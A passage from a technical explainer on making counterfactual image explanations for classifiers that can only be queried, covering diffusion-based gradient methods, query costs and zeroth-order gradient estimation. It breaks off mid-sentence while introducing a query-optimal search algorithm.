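# Counterfactual Image Explanations for Classifiers That Can Only Be Queried

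## What a counterfactual image is, and what query-only access means

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Many people who depend on a classifier don't have a copy of it, so they send a picture to an online service and get an answer back. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a face, gets the answer "young", and wants to know what change to the photograph would have produced "old". Grey hair might do it, or deeper lines around the mouth, or something unrelated to age, such as dim lighting. One way to find out is to make a second photograph, as close to the first as possible, that the same classifier assigns to "old".

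That second photograph is a counterfactual image. Most methods for making one rely on the classifier's gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how much the output would change if that value changed slightly. Computing the gradient normally requires the classifier's weights, the internal numbers learned in training, which commercial providers usually keep private. The user in the example has query-only access, so they can only send pictures and read the classifier's answers.

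### Counterfactual images, heatmaps and adversarial examples

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this class rather than that one?" For a face classified as young, the user wants to know only what separates it from a face the classifier would call old. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the form of answer that computer scientists adopted. Their explanations are statements that the score was p because certain variables had certain values, and would have been p′ if those variables had taken other values while the rest stayed the same. In one of their examples, a network predicts law students' first-year grades, and a student with an entrance-exam score of 39 learns that a 34 would have produced an exactly average prediction. In a photograph, the variables are pixels. Nobody could make sense of a list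 of several thousand changed pixel values, so the explanation is a picture.

The statement is about the classifier, not ageing. An accurate portrait of this person at seventy could be a poor explanation if the classifier in fact responds to spectacles. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) make the same point about medical scans in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. They argue that if a small change unrelated to disease moves a scan from "healthy" to "diseased", an auditor wants to see that change.

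A heatmap colours the regions of the original picture that influenced the classifier's output, so it shows where the evidence for "young" is. If the area around the eyes lights up, the user still has to guess whether wrinkles, glasses or a different skin tone would have changed the result. Some changes, such as shifts in colour or image quality, have no specific location to highlight. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions these as things a counterfactual can reveal and a heatmap may miss.

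Adversarial examples are harder to distinguish from counterfactual images. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, define an adversarial example as an input slightly perturbed to cause a misclassification. A person typically sees no meaningful difference between the original and the perturbed image. A counterfactual image also needs a small change that produces a new class, and Wachter and colleagues called the search for the smallest such change "a counterfactual by a different name". The two differ in the content of the change. For a counterfactual, Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, ask for a minimal semantic change, meaning one that a person could recognise and name, such as feathers that change the answer from "fish" to "bird". Invisible speckle might change the answer for the face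 to "old" just as reliably, but the user would learn only that the classifier is fragile, not how hair or wrinkles affect its answer.

### The objective

Researchers usually write the search as the minimisation of a single quantity. In the notation of Sobieski and Biecek, slightly simplified, it is

L(x′) = f(x′) + λ · s(x, x′)

Here x is the original photograph and x′ is a candidate counterfactual. The classifier's score for the candidate, f(x′), is positive for "young" and negative for "old", so lowering it moves the candidate towards "old". s(x, x′) measures how much the candidate differs from the original. A common choice is LPIPS, a learned distance that tracks how different two images look to people. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

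In a made-up example, the original photograph scores +2, a light edit scores −0.5 at a distance of 0.2, and a heavy edit scores −3 at a distance of 0.9. The best image has the lowest total of score plus λ times distance. With λ = 1, that is the heavy edit, at −2.1 against −0.3 for the light edit. With λ = 5, it is the light edit, at 0.5 against 1.5 for the heavy one. With λ = 15, the light edit totals 2.5 and the original only 2, so the original is best and the class doesn't change. Wachter and colleagues instead multiplied the classifier's term by λ, and raised λ step by step until the output was close enough to the target.

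The choice of distance matters at least as much, and researchers disagree about it. Kelly and colleagues, who want to audit a model, find a close image that the classifier puts in the target class most informative, whether or not it looks realistic. Bender and colleagues warn against taking closeness too literally. If a face is already near the border between "smiling" and "serious", the smallest edit that changes its label may be a faint combination of unrelated pixels. They would rather see a clear change to one feature, the mouth. Bender and colleagues seem right for the user with the young face, since an edit too faint to see explains nothing. An engineer looking for faults might prefer the closest image that changes the label.

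The user can evaluate this formula without seeing inside the classifier. One query gives f(x′), and the user can compute s(x, x′) on their own. Without the gradient, though, they can't calculate which of the many possible edits to x′ would lower the total, so they have to try edits and compare the results.

### Levels of access

How much a user can learn by comparing two answers depends on what the service returns. Ilyas and colleagues sorted real systems by what they return, and the table uses their examples from 2018.

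| Level | What the user can read | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | The full model, including how the output changes with each pixel | A model whose weights are public |
| All class scores | A number for every class | Clarifai's detector of explicit images |
| Top few scores | Numbers for the leading classes only | Google Cloud Vision |
| Labels only | The winning class, or an ordered list of class names | Google Photos |

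When the classifier returns all class scores, the user can see that an edit lowered the face's "young" score from 0.95 to 0.91 and is therefore worth pursuing. If it returns only the label, both pictures come back as "young" and the edit looks useless. The first term of the objective then stays flat until an edit changes the predicted class.

One service can mix these levels. For Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the AWS *FaceDetail* page lists a confidence level for whether a face is smiling, has a beard or wears glasses, but not for age. The AWS *AgeRange* page defines age as two whole numbers, a lowest and a highest estimate, such as 4–6 for a child of five. To learn what would make a face "old", a user first has to decide which range counts as old, and then look for edits large enough to change one of those numbers.

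The phrase "black box" can refer to different levels of access. Ilyas and colleagues use it when the user sees the probability of every class. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as sending inputs and analysing outputs, but count a model's sampling probabilities as a "grey-box" extra. They also describe an arrangement in which an auditor runs gradient computations on the provider's machines without being able to copy the weights. *UNBOX* (2026) uses the strictest definition, which also rules out access to the training data and the class definitions. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, call their method completely black-box. It needs only predictions from the classifier, but they also give it the classifier's training images.

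The paper by Wachter and colleagues has "black box" in its title, but its method uses gradients. They ran all their experiments with ADAM, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and credited the efficiency of the search to modern classifiers being differentiable. The model is a black box to the person who receives the explanation, who need not understand its internal logic, but whoever computes the explanation has access to the model's internals.

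Queries also cost money and take time. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* page lists face detection at $0.0010 per image for the first million images in a month, with lower rates after that. A thousand queries about one photograph cost a dollar at the first rate, and a thousand queries for each of 10,000 photographs in the same month would cost an auditor about $7,200. Speed may limit the auditor more than price. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* page, the default limit for image operations is between 5 and 100 calls per second, depending on the operation and the region, though customers can request more. Those ten million queries would take 23 days at 5 calls per second and 28 hours at 100.

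A service's answers to the same inputs can also change over time. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, sent the same inputs to commercial prediction services between 2020 and 2022 and compared the results. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 pairings of service and dataset. Services that classify emotions from faces hardly changed, while IBM's speech service changed 20.6% of its answers on a set of spoken digits within about a year, with a 4% gain in accuracy. Scores sometimes changed when labels did not. Because these comparisons span months and years, they provide little evidence about whether two calls made a second apart would differ. They do matter for any explanation that someone keeps on file, since a counterfactual that only just crosses into "old" could be classified as "young" again after an update.

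An explanation for one provider's classifier does not carry over to another's. *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019) reports a photograph whose top label was "carrot" from one vision service, "indoor" from another and "spoon" from a third. Some services returned several top labels with equal confidence, which leaves no single winning class to flip.

### Who has only queries

People limited to query access include customers of commercial services and outside auditors. Casper and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, the publicly known voluntary audits of leading proprietary AI systems had mainly relied on queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get at least query access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit and shows how that system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues think query access is far from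 enough. They point out that many black-box counterfactual explanations are misleading because they fail to identify which input features cause the output.

These positions are compatible, as a counterfactual image shows. Anyone can check with one query that the classifier answers "old" for the second photograph. The claim that it does so because of the grey hair is an interpretation, and a doubtful one if the edit also darkened the background.

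In medicine, access may be deliberately limited to queries. Gradients can leak information about a model's training data, and Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that withholding them helps protect patients' records. Other classifiers, such as decision trees and systems that apply a hand-written rule to a neural network's score, have no useful gradient because their output changes in jumps. A query-only method works the same way on all of these classifiers.

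### Realistic images and how researchers score them

A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, the size Jeanneret and colleagues use for faces, is a list of 196,608 numbers. A list filled in at random looks like static. Realistic photographs make up a tiny part of all possible lists, and researchers call this part the image manifold. Wachter and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie slightly outside it. Bender and colleagues accordingly restrict the counterfactual search to the manifold, looking for the x′ on it that is nearest to x and for which f(x′) is below zero.

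No one has a formula for the manifold, so researchers approximate it with a generator, a model trained to produce realistic images. Many generators work from a latent code, a short list of numbers from which they can rebuild a picture. Sobieski and Biecek use one whose code typically has 512 numbers, with a separate noise component for fine detail such as single strands of hair. Adding the same short list of numbers to the code of any face can, for example, give it a moustache. Searching over 512 numbers is far easier than searching over 196,608 pixel values, and most of the images tried will at least look like faces.

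Most generators in the recent work are diffusion models. To train one, researchers mix a real image x with random noise ε to get √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε. The image is almost intact when a is near 1 and almost gone when a is near 0. The network learns to estimate the noise in these mixtures. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise, removes a little of the estimated noise, and repeats until the image is clean. A text prompt or a latent code can steer each step.

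A counterfactual has to start from the user's own photograph, so the process must also run in reverse, from image to noise. The original sampling procedure adds randomness as it runs, which makes it difficult to recover a particular picture. A variant called DDIM (Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models) is deterministic, so a given noise pattern always leads to the same image. Running DDIM backwards, which is called inversion, turns a real photograph into noise that would approximately regenerate it. Removing the noise again under a different prompt or an altered code then produces an edited picture of the same person.

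A generator learns what old people tend to look like from its own training images, so it may add grey hair and a cardigan together, and the picture then does not show which of them the classifier responded to. Kelly and colleagues object that such methods explain one black box with another. Keeping edits on the manifold of realistic images also does not fully remove the adversarial problem. Bender and colleagues note that a classifier can have local quirks there too, so a minimal realistic edit may still exploit one.

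Most comparisons in this field use a few standard measures. The flip rate, or success rate, is the share of inputs for which the method changes the class as intended. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, and lower is better. Similarity scores compare each counterfactual with its original. For faces, one of these scores is based on whether a face-recognition model still matches the two images as the same person. A method can do well on all of these measures without showing what the classifier relied on. Bender and colleagues describe three diffusion-based methods as weaker on such measures. All three work without the classifier's gradient, and they include the methods by Jeanneret and colleagues and by Sobieski and Biecek.

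## What the classifier's gradient supplies when it is available

By the usual measures, the best counterfactual images come from methods that follow the classifier's gradient, so these methods set the standard for judging query-only ones. For the young face at 256 by 256 pixels, a single backward pass through the network computes all 196,608 entries of the gradient g. For a small change δ to the photograph x,

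f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g · δ

where g · δ means multiplying the change in each pixel value by its gradient entry and adding up the results. The sign of an entry shows whether to raise or lower that value to bring the score closer to "old". Its size shows how much the value matters. One calculation therefore yields a direction of change for the whole image and also a map of where changes have the most effect.

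### Why the raw gradient produces adversarial examples

Suppose the face scores +2, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the gradient entries average 0.002 in size (these numbers are made up). Moving all 196,608 values by 0.006 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 196,608 × 0.002 × 0.006, or about 2.4, which changes the classification to "old". Each value moves by about 1.5 of the 256 brightness levels on an ordinary screen, which nobody would notice. If the edit could change only 5% of the values, such as those around the eyes, each would have to move by about 26 levels, and a person would see it. The invisible edit has the smaller sum of squared changes, so a search that penalises that sum favours it.

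Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, note that Wachter and colleagues avoided this problem because their examples had few variables. When Boreiko and colleagues ran the search on an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the classifier became highly confident in the target class although the resulting images showed no feature of that class. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) gives the same reason that Wachter and colleagues suspected, which is that such images can lie off the image manifold, where a classifier easily makes mistakes.

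One remedy is adversarial training, in which engineers alter images to fool the classifier during training and teach it to give the right label anyway. The gradients of the resulting "robust" classifier often look like changes a person would make. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute this to how the classifier's output changes around the image manifold. If the output barely changes when an image moves off the manifold but does change when the image moves along it, the direction of steepest change must lie mostly along the manifold.

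Boreiko and colleagues could therefore follow a robust classifier's gradient in pixel space without a generator. They found that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had learned to associate watermarks with Granny Smith apples. But their two robust models label only about 58% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and an auditor has to explain the classifier that the provider runs.

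Searching a generator's latent codes instead of pixels doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) shows two ways gradient steps on a latent code can still end in an adversarial example. The steps can move the code to a region where the output no longer looks real, or they can stop at a realistic picture of the original class with just enough altered detail to fool the classifier. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar failure, in which following the gradient directly in a compressed image space produced only imperceptible changes.

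In their solution, Zaher and colleagues start with a real image of the target class and draw a path of latent codes between it and the original image. They measure the path's length with features from a robust model, then move the target end closer to the original for as long as it keeps the target label.

### Steering the denoising: DiME

Diffusion models allow a different arrangement, in which the gradient pushes the image towards the target class and each denoising step pulls it back towards realistic pictures. This technique, classifier guidance, comes from Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, who wanted better generated images and were not trying to explain a classifier. At each step the diffusion model proposes a slightly cleaner image, in the form of an average μ and a spread Σ. Guidance moves the average to

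μ + Σ · ∇ log p(y | z)

where z is the current noisy image, p(y | z) is the probability the classifier gives to class y, and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to z. Ho and Salimans, in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), observed that one can read this procedure as a gradient-based attack on the classifier. There is a practical obstacle too. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy images, while the classifier a user wants explained has normally seen only clean ones.

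Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, found a way around the noise and built the first diffusion-based method for counterfactual images, DiME. It works as follows:

1. Add noise to the original photograph up to step 60 of a 200-step schedule, which leaves the coarse structure intact.
2. Take the current clean image (at first, the original) and compute the gradient of a loss that combines the classifier's error on the target class with the perceptual distance from the original.
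3. Divide this gradient by √a, where a is the proportion from the noise formula in the previous section, and use the result to shift the next denoising step. The division is a shortcut, because an exact conversion would mean backpropagating through every denoising step, which takes too much memory.
4. Denoise the shifted image completely, without guidance, to get a new clean image for the classifier. Then go back to step 2, one noise level lower.

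If the class hasn't changed by the end, DiME starts again with more weight on the classifier. Step 4 makes the method slow because it needs about 60 denoising passes the first time, 59 the next and so on, or roughly 1,800 for one explanation.

Jeanneret and colleagues tested DiME on CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "young". DiME changed the class of 97.6% of faces for smiling and 98.9% for young. A face-recognition model matched 98.3% of the edited faces to the original person for smiling, but only 95.3% for young. The researchers tentatively suggest that the match rate is lower for young because the gradient for age spreads over the whole face, while the gradient for a smile concentrates around the mouth.

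A comparison of DiME variants, on a small subset of the data, comes close to measuring what the gradient contributes. Adding noise and removing it with no guidance flipped 8.6% of faces. Guidance from a gradient computed on the noisy image raised this to 19.7%, and full DiME reached 97.9%. Without gradients, DiME fails at step 2, because only the distance from the original would remain and nothing would push the face towards "old". Another variant, which computed the gradient once on the original photograph and reused it at every step, flipped 70.0% of faces, with an FID about twice as bad as DiME's. The right direction changes as the image changes, so a query-only method can't rely for long on a direction it works out once.

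### An attack through a filter: ACE

A year later the same team turned the adversarial attack itself into an explanation. The method, ACE, comes from Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. Before the classifier sees a candidate x′, ACE adds a little noise to it and lets a diffusion model remove the noise. Call this filter F. The attack then looks for the x′ that minimises

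L(F(x′)) + λ · d(x′, x)

where L is the classifier's error on the target class and d is a pixel distance. Fine speckle doesn't survive the filter, so it no longer helps the attack, and the gradient has to find changes that do survive. ACE makes 50 gradient updates. Each gradient must travel back through the classifier and through every denoising step, so on CelebA the filter uses only 5 steps of a 50-step schedule.

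The filter may also change the hair or the background. ACE therefore compares the attacked image with the original, marks the areas that differ most, and has the diffusion model repaint only those areas. At every denoising step, it pastes the original, with matching noise, over everything else. The rest of the final picture is then identical to the original, which also makes ACE's FID look better than it should. On CelebA's smile task, the average number of facial attributes that changed fell from 3.48 after the attack to 2.94 after repainting. ACE needs about 500 diffusion passes per explanation and runs 3.6 times faster than DiME.

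Jeanneret and colleagues also checked some of their explanations with new photographs. Many of the edits from "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed one person in the same scene, first without a frown and then with one, and the classifier's answer changed from young to old. Other edits suggested that the classifier mistook high cheekbones for a smile, and a photograph of an unsmiling person with high cheekbones confirmed this. These are single photographs, but unlike a flip rate, they test the claim about the classifier directly.

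Without gradients, ACE fails at the attack step, because its 50 updates follow the gradient. The repainting would still work, because it needs only the original and an edited image. A query-only method could reuse the repainting unchanged and use one more query to check that the repainted image keeps its new class.

### Filtering the gradient: DVCE and LDCE

Counterfactuals are harder to generate for ImageNet than for faces. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a comparison in which DiME flipped none of the images in three pairs of ImageNet classes, such as sorrel horse and zebra. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) reports that guidance from an ordinary ImageNet classifier hardly altered the picture, even though the classifier received denoised images. The diffusion model had not removed the adversarial part of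 the gradient.

Their method, DVCE, adds a second, robust classifier. At each step it takes the robust classifier's gradient and, if that is more than 30 degrees from the original classifier's gradient, replaces it with the nearest direction within 30 degrees. A step at 30 degrees still gains cos 30°, or about 87%, of what a step of the same length in the steepest direction would gain, so the image keeps moving towards the target class. In a study, 20 users found the changes meaningful in 62.0% of DVCE's images, against 48.4% for Boreiko and colleagues' pixel-space method. The classifier being explained in that study was itself robust, so DVCE didn't need the 30-degree rule. The result therefore supports using a diffusion model but doesn't test the rule.

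Farid and colleagues object that the second classifier itself influences DVCE's images. Their alternative, LDCE, uses the diffusion model in its place. A diffusion model that accepts a class name predicts slightly different noise with the name than without it, and the difference points towards that class. LDCE compares this direction with the classifier's gradient, patch by patch, and sets the gradient to zero wherever the angle between them is too large.

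On ImageNet, the version that uses class labels had an FID of 14.03, compared with 21.70 without the filter, but the flip rate fell from 98.4% to 83.1%. Some of the lost flips were probably adversarial. Others may have been real quirks of the classifier that the diffusion model didn't recognise, and an auditor would want to see those. The version that uses text prompts lost about as many flips and barely improved the FID.

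Both filters need the original classifier's gradient. Without it, DVCE could only follow the robust classifier and would explain that classifier instead, while LDCE would have nothing to filter.

### Masks made from gradients: MaskDiME and FiRe

DiME used the classifier's gradient to decide how to change the image and let it act on every pixel. MaskDiME, by Guo and colleagues, also uses the gradient to decide where to edit. It replaces DiME's repeated full denoising with a one-step estimate of the clean image. At each step it computes the gradient of the classifier's error and ranks the pixels by the size of their gradient entries. For a smile, the top 5% form a mask, and guidance changes the noisy image only inside that mask. A smaller mask, made of the top half of those pixels, controls what changes in the clean image given to the classifier. Guo and colleagues added the smaller mask because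 the classifier's gradient weakens as the image nears the target class, and the terms that keep the image close to the original then outweigh it.

MaskDiME runs more than 30 times faster than DiME. On CelebA's smile task, it flips the classifier's prediction for every face, with an FID of 0.71 against DiME's 3.17. In its ablation, strong guidance without a mask also flipped every prediction, but with an FID of 15.94. Adding a fixed mask lowered the FID to 4.21, and recomputing the mask at every step lowered it to 0.71. For this task, the gradient's direction was enough to flip the prediction, and most of the gain in realism came from knowing where to edit. Guo and colleagues warn that on ImageNet, noisy gradients can put the mask in the wrong place.

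FiRe, by Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, appeared in August 2026 and adds a rule for when to stop. Earlier diffusion methods edit while the noise level falls. Early edits are hard to confine, and late ones may be too weak. FiRe mixes the photograph with 40% noise once and stays at that level for up to 15 updates. In each update it

- averages the gradient over 20 slightly perturbed copies of the current image, and marks the largest connected area with high values;
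- adds that area to a mask that remembers every area marked so far, and takes a gradient step on the noisy image inside the mask;
- predicts a clean image in one pass, and blends it into the original around the area it has just marked;
- stops if the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 0.85.

The steps shrink as the probability approaches 0.85, so a face whose classification is easy to flip doesn't change more than it needs to. FiRe took 6.37 minutes to make 1,000 explanations of smiles on CelebA, about a third of MaskDiME's time. But FiRe needs its own generator for each dataset, and training the one for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four graphics processors. On the larger images of CelebA-HQ, updates without a mask gave an FID of 19.13. FiRe's mask lowered it to 3.97, adapting the step size then lowered it to 3.47, and stopping early lowered it to 1.98. FiRe also removed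 pacemakers from chest X-rays and changed the classifier's answer every time.

Without gradients, MaskDiME and FiRe could compute neither the mask nor the update inside it. FiRe's stopping test would still work, because it uses only a score.

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the newest method in this line, returns to filtering. It compares the push from the classifier's gradient with the direction in which the generator is already moving the image, and weakens only the part of the push that opposes that direction. On the smile task of CelebA-HQ, its FID is 2.18, close to the 1.98 for FiRe, which the paper's comparison omits. It locates the edit with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that uses the classifier's internal activations as well as its gradients, so it depends even more on access to the model.

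### What a query-only method has to find elsewhere

The table shows where four of these methods get their direction, location and stopping point. The scores are for smiles on CelebA and come from *FiRe*, by Zeng and colleagues.

| Method | Direction | Location | Stopping point | FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Gradient on the fully denoised image | No restriction | End of the denoising; retry with stronger guidance if the class is unchanged | 3.17 | 97.2% |
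| ACE | Gradient through classifier and filter | Difference between attacked image and original | 50 updates | 1.27 | 97.6% |
| MaskDiME | Gradient on a one-step estimate | Largest gradient entries | As DiME | 0.71 | 100% |
| FiRe | Gradient through a one-step generator | Largest gradient entries, with memory | Target probability of 0.85, or 15 updates | 0.69 | 100% |

A person with only queries has to replace all three.

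The direction in which to change the image is the hardest thing to get from queries, because a query only scores a finished candidate. The search also needs a new direction as the image changes, as DiME's 70% variant showed.

A method can locate the right change after editing the image, as ACE does, but only if the edit already contains that change along with the unnecessary ones. To know where to edit beforehand, the user needs some other way to find the parts of the image that matter to the classifier.

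The stopping point is the easiest to replace if the service returns scores, since FiRe's test needs only one query per candidate. If the service returns only labels, the user can see that the class has changed but not the new class's score. A version of DiME that stopped guiding as soon as the class changed flipped the class of 97.3% of faces, almost as many as the full method, but the classifier gave the target class an average probability of only 0.65 on those images, compared with 0.92 for full DiME.

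## What it costs to replace the gradient with queries

A user who can only query the classifier can estimate its gradient by changing one pixel value slightly, recording how the score changes, and repeating this for every other value. If the service returns scores, this works on any classifier whose score changes smoothly. However, it takes many queries because it tests each pixel value separately.

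### Measuring one value at a time

The standard formula, called a central difference, estimates the gradient entry for pixel value k as

[f(x + εeₖ) − f(x − εeₖ)] / 2ε

where ε is a small step and eₖ is an array with a 1 at position k and 0 everywhere else. Each entry takes two queries. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 grey pixels has 784 values and needs 1,568 queries, while the face at 256 by 256 pixels needs 393,216. At an assumed ten queries a second, that is about eleven hours for a single gradient. At Amazon Rekognition's first price tier, it would cost $393.

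Computing the gradient with the weights takes very little work compared with estimating it from queries. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, recalls a result from the early 1980s that a program can compute all the entries of a gradient with at most four times the work of computing the function once, however many entries there are.

Alibi, Seldon's open-source explanation library, offers numerical gradients as a fallback. Its basic method, documented in Seldon's *CF*, loosely follows the search by Wachter and colleagues and accepts a prediction function in place of a model. The example settings allow 1,000 steps for each of ten values of λ, which could mean 15.7 million queries for one digit, although the search can stop early. In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) report that a similar search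 with exact gradients took an average of 5,158 steps to find a satisfactory counterfactual for a digit. With central differences, the same search would need 8.1 million queries, which would take more than nine days at ten queries a second.

*Counterfactuals guided by prototypes on MNIST*, a notebook in the Alibi library's documentation, compares run times using a local classifier of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One explanation took 966 seconds with numerical gradients and 7 seconds without the classifier's term in the loss. The second run was faster partly because it was allowed half as many steps. Both runs turned the digit into a 6.

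The fast run gets its direction from a prototype, an encoding built from training images that the classifier assigns to another class. The search pulls the digit towards the prototype and queries the classifier once per step to check whether the label has changed. This uses few queries, but the user needs a representative sample of images, and the direction no longer depends on how changes to this digit affect the classifier's output. The result shows what a nearby 6 looks like and roughly when the classifier labels it a 6.

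Rounding can also hide the effect of changing a single pixel. In the made-up example from the previous section, the gradient entries averaged 0.002 in size, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing one value by a single brightness level out of 256 would change the score by about 0.000008. A service that reports four decimal places would return the same score before and after the change.

### Measuring along random directions

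Changing every pixel value at once gives a stronger signal. If the user moves each value randomly by about one level, the score in that example typically changes by about 0.0035, which is over 400 times as much. The random-direction estimator uses this. The user draws an array u of d random numbers, one for each pixel value, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They query the original and a slightly shifted copy, and compute

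ĝ = [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ · u

where μ is a small step. If the score rises, ĝ points along u, and if it falls, ĝ points the other way. One such estimate is nearly worthless, but as Nesterov shows, the average over all directions approaches the true gradient g when μ is small.

The cosine of the angle between g and ĝ, the average of q such estimates, is a useful measure of how good ĝ is. It gives the change in score from a small step along ĝ as a fraction of the change from a step of the same length along g, the steepest direction. A perfect direction has a cosine of 1 and a useless one has a cosine of 0.

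For small μ, the fraction in the formula equals u · g, so a single estimate is (u · g)u. If the first axis lies along g, the estimate's squared length is |g|² times u₁²(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²). The average of u₁⁴ is 3, and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1, so the average squared length is (d + 2)|g|². A single estimate is therefore typically far longer than the gradient, and almost all of the extra length is in irrelevant directions.

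Averaging q estimates shrinks the irrelevant part. The squared length of the average contains q products of an estimate with itself, each worth (d + 2)|g|² on average, and q(q − 1) products of two different estimates, each worth |g|². Dividing the sum by q² gives |g|²(q + d + 1)/q. The average of ĝ · g is |g|², so for large q

cosine ≈ √(q / (q + d + 1))

This fits the proof in *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Lin, Song and Xu, 2025) that the same estimator has a mean squared error of (d + 1)/q times |g|². The table applies the cosine formula to a digit, a photograph and a latent code of 512 numbers.

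| Random directions (q) | Latent code, d = 512 | Digit, d = 784 | Photograph, d = 196,608 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

With a thousand directions, the estimate for the photograph is 86 degrees away from the true gradient. To get within 30 degrees, the tolerance that DVCE uses, a user would need about 590,000 directions. Central differences would give almost the exact gradient with only 393,216 queries.

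The waste comes from averaging, because random directions overlap a little and a plain average counts the overlap more than once. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019) argues that, for the same number of samples, solving for the gradient that fits all the answers is more accurate. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, show that the squared cosine averages q/d when the directions are at right angles to one another. Correcting for the overlap makes no visible difference with 1,000 directions in the photograph, because random directions in so many dimensions barely overlap. It matters a lot in the latent code, where 512 directions and one query on the original recover the whole gradient, while a plain average of 1,000 directions reaches a cosine of only 0.81.

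### Many rough steps or a few good ones

A search doesn't need an accurate gradient at every step, because it could take many rough steps, each along a single random direction, and the errors would cancel over time. In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) prove that such methods usually need at most n times more iterations than ordinary gradient methods, where n is the number of variables. The result is for convex functions, where a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. A classifier's score is not convex, so the factor is only a guide for images.

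If replacing each gradient step with two-query steps really multiplies the number of steps by the number of values in the image, it saves no queries over estimating the gradients by central differences. ACE makes 50 gradient updates, and a 256 by 256 color image has 196,608 values, so either method would need 19.7 million queries. At ten queries a second, that would take about 23 days.

Lin and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed number of queries between steps. With the best step size, their analysis guarantees progress proportional to q/(q + d + 1) for a step that uses q directions, or 1/(q + d + 1) per direction. Progress per direction is greatest when q is 1, so they conclude that averaging several directions per step never makes better use of the queries. However, they don't count the query on the unshifted image, which all the directions in a step can share. If that query is counted,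 using a few hundred directions per step nearly halves the total time for the photograph, to about 11 days. Users who can send queries in parallel have a further reason to use many directions per step.

More precise measurement wouldn't remove the dependence on d, which comes from choosing directions without knowing where the gradient points. According to *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025), even if the user knew the exact slope along each random direction, the variance of a single estimate would still be d − 1 times |g|².

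A good guess about the gradient's direction can therefore replace many random directions. Cheng and colleagues analyse a search that adds one such guess, for example the previous step's estimate or the gradient of a surrogate model, to the random directions. If the guess has a squared cosine of D with the true gradient, the expected squared cosine of the combined estimate is D + (1 − D) · q/(d − 1). A guess with a cosine of only 0.3 has D = 0.09, and a user would need about 17,700 random directions to do as well in the photograph.

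### When the service returns only labels

None of these estimators works if the service returns only the winning class, because the original and the slightly shifted copy get the same label and the estimate is zero. Cheng and colleagues mention search methods that need to know only which of two images scores higher. Two identical labels don't show that either, so the user has no direction to search in until an edit changes the class.

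One approach is to sample at random, further and further from the original, until the label changes. Van Looveren and Klaise cite an earlier method that does this in growing spheres around the input. It works well for a loan application with a dozen variables, but poorly for the made-up face, which scores +2. If all gradient entries have about the same size and the score stays roughly linear, the nearest image with a different label is about 2.3 away, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Along a typical random direction, the boundary is about 1,000 away. An all-black image and an all-white image are only 443 apart, so the search would usually run out of possible images before the label changed.

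The user can also start with a photograph the classifier already labels "old" and blend it with the original. Ten queries, each halving the remaining interval, find where the label changes, to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images. But the blend at that point looks like a double exposure of two people and explains very little.

### How many queries the nearest counterfactual needs

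Suppose the user divides the photograph into 100 regions instead of working with individual pixels, and can either keep each region or replace it in one fixed way. To find the smallest set of replacements that changes the label, a brute-force search tries the 100 single regions, then the 4,950 pairs, then the 161,700 sets of three. At ten queries a second, the sets of three take four and a half hours, and the 3,921,225 sets of four would take four and a half days.

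Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, worked out how far a cleverer search could improve on this. Their bounds use the following quantities:

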